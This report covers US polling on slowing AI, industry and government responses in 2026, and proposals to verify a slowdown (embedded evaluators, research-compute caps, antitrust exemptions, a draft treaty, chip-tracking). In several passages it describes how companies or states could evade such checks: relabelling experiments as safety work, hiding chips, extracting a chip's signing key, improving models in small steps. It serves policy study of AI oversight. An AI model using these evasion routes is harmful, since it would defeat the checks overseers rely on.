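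In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but that the public wants to slow AI development rather than stop it.

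Most Americans already wanted AI development to slow down before the warnings of September 2026. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down, and an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that it needed to slow. The pollsters and questions were different, so the lower figure in 2026 is weak evidence that support fell. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation and chose which polls to include, but the other pollsters' results are similar. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a related question and found that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less.

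These majorities depend partly on the alternative pollsters offer. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll that contrasted slow development with mistakes. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes one that asked 1,509 adults about a pause without mentioning any downside. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) reports one that contrasted caution with the fear of falling behind China.

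| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, or quickly with mistakes along the way | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
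| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

The first question makes slowness sound attractive because hardly anyone likes mistakes. The Fox News question is a harder test because it includes the main argument against slowing down, and four in five voters still chose caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports AP-NORC results that point the same way. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

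However, none of these questions asked people to accept a definite loss, such as a smaller pension or a Chinese lead of a specified size. Someone can sincerely want AI to slow down and still change their mind when faced with such a loss.

### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

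The same researchers disagreed about the speed of AI progress. About 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose faster progress and 27 percent the current rate. AI researchers in 2023 therefore seem to have been less keen on slowing down than the public was, even though many of them thought a catastrophe was a real possibility.

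Their views may well have changed since. The 1,386 signatures on the July 2026 statement suggest they have, but the signers were self-selected. Nobody can calculate the percentage who support the statement without knowing how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

### Why concern barely moved votes

Three weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 85 percent named the economy, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. Other polls ranked the issues similarly. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and Iran as the leading issues in Gallup's October survey, and *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All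 Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said in a Newsweek discussion that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His figure is compatible with the 35 percent from October, because people in that poll could name as many issues as they liked. A voter who cares about AI may still vote because of another issue.

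Politicians respond to what changes votes. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want AI to slow down, but only one would switch candidates over it. A candidate who backs a slowdown gains at most one vote in 100. If that position also provokes an advertising campaign that loses the candidate two votes, the candidate ends up with fewer votes, even though most voters want a slowdown. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has the money for such campaigns. It announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in 2025, and its groups supported candidates from both parties.

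Congressional staff seem to have understood early that AI would not be a top issue for most voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6 percent named AI or data centres, while 93 percent named the cost of living.

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent said they would prefer a candidate who supported stricter limits on AI. But candidates also differ on other issues, and voters who want stricter limits may not know which party to support. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Pew Research Center found in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party's AI policy.

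Voters behaved very differently when a ballot question was only, or almost only, about AI. In November, 41 local contests concerned data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in how these places voted.

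Residents objected to electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", so these 40 results are weak evidence that voters want slower AI. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI also influenced residents. Even if it did, a company that one town turns away can build in the next, and Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, pointed out that parts of the country want the investment. Local refusals may make AI development more expensive, but they can't set its pace because each town controls only its own land.

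Most Americans know about the danger and would like the government to act, but few of them will punish a politician who doesn't.

### The calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company announced such a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year.

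Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they did not offer to slow down. These leaders knew about the danger, so ignorance of it cannot explain their companies' behaviour since then.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called instead for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and the United States did not adopt a prohibition.

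*Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, came from inside the industry. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a pace, so that the world has the option later, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

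Some signatories explained in personal comments what they hoped to achieve. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Common knowledge can help in a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it believes the other sees the same danger. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that the effort had to be international and that a badly designed one could make things worse.

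The call of 12 September 2026 went further because company heads backed slower development, not just the tools for it. Nine days earlier, on 3 September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. On the 6th it said it had built what it called an automated research intern, and Pachocki published his warning about scaling at full speed. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that on the 8th Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese wouldn't.

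Within a day of Amodei's first essay on pacing, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They set no common date, speed or penalty, so nobody could later accuse them of breaking a promise.

Over three years, calls to slow AI have come from people closer to those who decide how fast it develops, while the requests have mostly become milder. The 2023 letter demanded an immediate stop to training, but most of its signatories were not training models themselves. The employees who signed in 2026 could have refused to work on the next model, as Coxon did, but they asked for tools instead. An optimistic reading is that insiders know what is achievable. A call is also easier for a company to accept when it leaves the amount of slowing to be settled later.

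### How governments have responded

The American government had already shown in June 2026 that it could keep a model off the market. An executive order that month set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

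This is the clearest case of a government forcing a frontier developer to hold something back, and it came from an administration that mostly opposes AI regulation. The restriction lasted 19 days and limited who could use two finished models, which does not by itself stop a company from training the next one. Outsiders can't easily judge how the government uses this power. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

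On 29 September, 17 days after the company heads called for a slower pace, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should have:

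1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
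4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Suppose each of the first three layers would catch 80 percent of dangerous flaws. If they work independently, 0.8 percent of flaws get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the internal team and the auditor both rely on the first layer's monitoring records, a flaw missing from those records gets past all three, and together they may catch little more than one layer would. The accord's value therefore depends on how independent the outside auditors are. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

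Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties and includes no penalties, though its text mentions that governments might eventually make its measures law. It also sets no limit on how fast companies can develop AI. A company could run all four layers well and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow, unless the board's committee paused the work until staff fixed a problem. On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building more data centres.

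Congress can make such duties binding. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban, which goes further than pacing, but it has not been enacted. Amodei suggested a less drastic bill in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses its five parts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pacing of frontier development in general.

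Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should stop states from passing stricter ones. In 2025 some legislators tried to block state regulation of AI without putting any federal rules in its place, which Mowshowitz calls "absurd". Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. One state law, which California passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not restrict how fast they work.

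British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement published by his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. However, less than two weeks before Burnham's statement, Trump had told other leaders that America opposed global regulation.

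A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British law devoted to AI. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Much like the companies, Britain prefers to wait for others before binding itself.

| Response | Is it binding? | Does it limit the speed of development? |
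|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | No, the framework is voluntary | No |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Yes, under export controls | No, it limited their use for 19 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | No |
| Sanders's proposed ban | Only if it becomes law | It would if it became law |
| Amodei's proposed bill | Only if it becomes law | Yes, through two of its five parts |
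| Manchester Compact | Nobody has negotiated it yet | Not in the outline Burnham gave |

### Whether development slowed after September

Judging by the models companies released, development did not slow in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra, its second flagship in less than three months, even though it had cancelled a model in between.

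The Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used at Anthropic, gives a rough measure of the improvement. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 67 days earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would be 2.6 points in 67 days. It rose by 5, nearly twice as much. Epoch AI found soon afterwards that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so the improvement was not confined to one company.

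Two records are weak evidence of a trend, because each score is an estimate and records come in jumps. If the next record took until spring, the average rate would fall again. But the figures do rule out a noticeable slowdown.

The scores would not reveal a small slowdown. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points. Even if OpenAI's 11-day pause in September had delayed the final model by its full length, the effect would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores. A much larger slowdown would also take time to show. If the leading companies had halved their pace on 12 September, the best score by early December would be less than 2 points below the old trend, and the gap would take a year to reach 7 points.

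Decisions also take time to have an effect. Companies spend months training and testing a model, so much of the work on the November releases must have been done before the September calls. Models released in 2027 will be better evidence of what the companies decided. Spending plans cover a longer period, and they don't suggest that investors expect restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5 percent of the American economy in 2027.

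A fair test would compare the actual pace with what it would have been without the warnings. If AI is speeding up its own development as much as METR thinks, companies could be holding back a little and still be moving faster than last year. OpenAI's statement that its new rules are slowing releases could be true even though its models improved quickly, but a company that had changed nothing could say the same.

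### Awareness without restraint, or restraint that needs time

One reading of these events is that people now recognize the danger, but this has made little difference. Since at least 2023, the public has wanted slower AI and company heads have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, yet the best models are still improving at least as fast as they were then. On this reading, the problem is the incentives described in the race models, and another warning will not help.

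Alternatively, restraint may have begun, and three months may be too short to judge it. Before 2026, no leading company had backed a general slowdown. Since July, OpenAI has paused training and dropped a planned release over alignment concerns, six companies have accepted outside audits in principle, and the American and Chinese governments have started to talk. Laws and treaties usually take years, and the first three months produce mostly speeches.

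The second reading fits how companies have handled individual models better than it fits the pace of the field. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released a stronger model within two months. A company that wants each product to meet a standard would act this way, even while developing the next product as quickly as possible. No company is known to have withheld a model it considered safe, or delayed training one, simply to give the rest of the world time to catch up.

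A law or contract that requires a company to wait would be stronger evidence of restraint, as would a pause that continues while a rival releases something better. Neither exists yet. If neither appears within a year and the index keeps rising at its present rate, it will be hard to keep arguing that restraint only needs time.

Whether governments have a year to spare depends on how fast AI is accelerating. If the naive extrapolation that worries Cotra is right, superintelligence could arrive before the G20 has agreed on a text for the Manchester Compact. But governments have time to negotiate one if powerful technologies spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

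## How a slowdown could be measured and enforced

A law that slowed AI development would have to limit something people can count. Test scores are a poor choice, because they exist only after a company has trained a model, and a company could withhold its best model from testers. Most proposals limit what goes into a model or what a company may do with it.

### What to limit

| What the rule limits | What it slows | How a company could get round it |
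|---|---|---|
| Training compute: the calculations that go into one model | Larger models | Use better algorithms, or spread the training over many small data centres |
| Research compute: the chips that run experiments | New algorithms and training methods | Label experiments as safety work or customer service |
| Automated research: the use of new models to build the next ones | Recursive self-improvement | Improve models in steps too small to count as new |
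| Deployment: the release of models | Use by customers and criminals | Keep the best models for internal use |

A company that faces only one of these limits can shift its effort elsewhere. If the law capped training runs but not experiments, a company could move chips from training to experiments, find a better algorithm, and train a stronger model with the same number of calculations.

Rivals also need to be able to check that a limit is working. In the earlier example of two developers, where each would lose 20 in a disaster, a developer did best to slow down if it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If it starts out only 40 percent confident, a promise from the rival won't change that, since a cheat would promise too. But if an auditor clears every honest company and catches half of the cheats, a clean report raises the developer's confidence to 57 percent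 (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5)), which is enough. The audit has to be better if companies expect to lose less in a disaster. With a loss of only 15, the developer would need to be 87.5 percent confident, and the auditor would have to catch more than 90 percent of cheats.

Anthropic acknowledged this need when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American, it said the leading companies would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. An audit could help resolve such doubts.

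### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The idea was partly tried early in 2026, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from misalignment in the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

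In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The six METR evaluators got company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to the update, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

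Anthropic cannot veto what its independent evaluators publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In its November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. Redactions should matter less when evaluators check compliance with a simple rule, because a statement that a company waited 14 days before using a new model for research reveals no trade secrets.

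Readers would still have to trust the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would solve the problem of revocation, but it would not weaken the social ties between METR's staff and the people they assess.

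Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

Even a fully independent evaluator would struggle to tell whether a model is safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing is more advanced than the science. For now, evaluators can more reliably check whether a company has stayed within a limit on days or chips than whether its safeguards are good enough.

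### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators by law, as one of five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Lifland set out the details:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block internal training and use as well as releases, but must follow a defined procedure.
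3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law blocks the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer.

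Suppose the next model takes 120 days to build with the help of today's model, and each new model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast. With a 75-day wait, researchers would have to start each project with an older model.

| Model | Days to build with no wait | Days to build with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 80 | 105 |
| Third | 53 | 78 |
| Fourth | 36 | 53 |

The fourth model arrives a little over two months late, and development is still accelerating. The AI Futures Project, using a much more detailed model, projects a similar delay for the full automation of AI research and a delay of about 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland calls the assumptions generous because the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a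 company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models a little at a time.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security work. It has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports.

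Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case six waits would add at most 84 days.

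Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that, because other research continues in the meantime, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Both may be right, since a company can lose a good part of its lead over its rivals in six weeks while the date when the world gets a dangerous model barely changes. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

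Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, although he expects its decisions to involve contested judgements. He disagrees with Amodei about relying on capability thresholds. An official applying a threshold has to decide whether a company's safeguards have kept up with its model, a judgement Cotra thinks nobody can yet make well. The AI Futures Project would rather limit computing power, because that requires less judgement.

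### A cap on research computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan, under which each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, how many chip-hours it took and whether the results went into training. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

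Once this works, companies would move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean give an example of a disclosure before and after such a move:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
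| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The estimate depends on how much research slows when it loses chips. A cut from 64 to 15 percent would leave researchers with less than a quarter of their computing power. If research output varies with the square root of the computing power available for experiments, as in Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, it would fall by about half. But the cap also covers the chips that run AI models doing research. If those models did nearly all the work, both the research labor and the computing power for experiments would fall to about a quarter, and so would output. The cap therefore becomes more effective as companies automate more of their research.

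Larsen and Dean's plan becomes less effective as companies buy more chips. If a company doubled its computing power every year, 15 percent of it in about two years would equal 64 percent of what the company has today. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system. They published the plan quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any of its details.

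Companies could sell much of the computing power they took away from research. In the example, the share that serves customers more than doubles, so a company might earn more in the short run by slowing down.

The weak point is deciding which jobs count toward the cap. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that this category is hard to define precisely. A loose definition would let companies call their experiments safety research, while a strict one would count some real safety research toward the cap, such as getting models to follow instructions more reliably. A company could also run secret experiments on undeclared chips, so the auditor needs to know how many chips the company has.

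### What competition law allows

AI companies could try to agree on a waiting period or a cap without a new law, but they would face the legal difficulty that Amodei has pointed out. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. A deal between rivals to develop or release products more slowly looks a lot like a plain agreement to restrict output, which courts normally condemn without asking whether it did any good.

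A concern for safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that, under antitrust law, competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. No court has ruled on a pact to slow AI, and judges may be more lenient towards shared technical standards than towards an agreement to limit the speed of development.

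A company can avoid antitrust trouble by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Publicly offering to slow down if others do is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a conference call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. The Commission might see an offer to pause dangerous research differently, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it.

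Antitrust law allows companies to lobby together for legislation, and if a law imposed the same limit on all of them, they would not need a private agreement. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although customers or competitors can still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

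Congress could write a similar exemption for AI. It would have to be narrow, because companies could otherwise use safety meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. This would be harder if the exemption covered only the pace of AI development, government officials attended the meetings, and the minutes were public.

### A draft treaty

An American law or exemption would not bind companies in other countries, so several groups have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from earlier arms-control treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft, written at MIRI. In it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades,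 while people continue to use existing AI.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that amount.

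Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the lower limit, where monitoring becomes mandatory, and about five years to reach the upper limit, where training is banned. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would find it hard to train a banned model.

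Better algorithms would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do the work of 432 of today's chips after three years. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

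The same trend weakens the limit on training. A model that takes 100 times the permitted number of calculations to train today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If AI has doubled the speed at which algorithms improve, as Cotra thinks possible at Anthropic, the number of calculations needed would fall to a ninth every year instead of a third.

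For this reason the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. If the ban slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the 100-fold gain would take about 11 years. Governments would enforce the ban with interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. But the research ban is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a secret project would need only a small fraction of those people and a new algorithm is far easier to hide than a building full of chips.

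Countries that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and as a last resort other members could disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan gives up benefits from AI as well as America's lead. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement in stages.

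### How states could check on each other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how countries that don't trust each other could verify an agreement. The countries would track chips from the few factories that make them, because secret data centres are hard to find and many small ones can work together on a single model. Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would check what the chips were being used for.

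| Method | What it could show | How ready it was in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | That declared chips stay in place | Countries could start at once if they let inspectors in |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Whether a secret project exists | Strong precedent in other fields |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needed better protection against tampering |
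| Inspectors slow the connections between groups of chips | That the groups are not training one large model together | Needed minor changes to existing technology |
| Inspectors re-run a sample of declared jobs | That a data centre's records are honest | Needed a data centre that both sides trust |
| A secure processor watches each chip | That the chip is doing its declared job | One version needed up to two years of work |

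A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answers with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in its place while the real chip was somewhere else.

Inspectors could limit large training runs by slowing the connections between groups of chips, because training moves far more data than answering questions does. Chips that train a model together have to keep sharing corrections to it. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, one full set of corrections takes up about 200 gigabytes, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. If a group of 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world, the group could still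 serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this check by reducing the amount of data that chips have to exchange.

Inspectors can catch false records by re-running a random sample of jobs. If 5 percent of the records were false, a sample of 50 would include at least one false record 92 percent of the time. But inspectors can sample only declared jobs on known chips, so the method depends on an accurate count of chips. Re-running jobs would also show a rival's inspectors how the jobs work, so both sides would need to trust the data centre where the inspectors run them.

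Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they allowed enough access. They also found that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research before they could be used. In the meantime, physical inspections could replace some of the missing technology, but inspectors in a data centre may see things that its owner wants to keep secret. A government that needed an agreement quickly would therefore have to accept more intrusion than one that had prepared.

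### Whether limits at home are enough

Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a slowdown within America could make the risks very small. He disagrees because he thinks the world needs many more years than America's lead over China can provide. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have America resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

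Scher and colleagues doubt that a deal between just America and China would last without global enforcement, because companies in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Amodei rejects a pause but, like his critics, wants to coordinate with China, so they disagree mainly about how much has to wait for an agreement.

Domestic measures could still prepare the way for international ones. A company that already logs its computing jobs for an American auditor would find it easier to show similar records to a foreign inspector. Amodei also supports the Chip Security Act, according to Mowshowitz. As introduced in 2025, this export-control bill would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which a treaty could also use. But China might not trust a tracking system that America designed. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether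 chips it sold in China contained back doors.

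## What earlier cases of technological restraint show

Scientists and governments have held back risky technologies before, sometimes for decades. How relevant these cases are to AI depends largely on five features: how many parties had to hold back, how much value they gave up, how visible the harm was, how easy it was to check for cheating, and whether a substitute existed.

### Recombinant DNA

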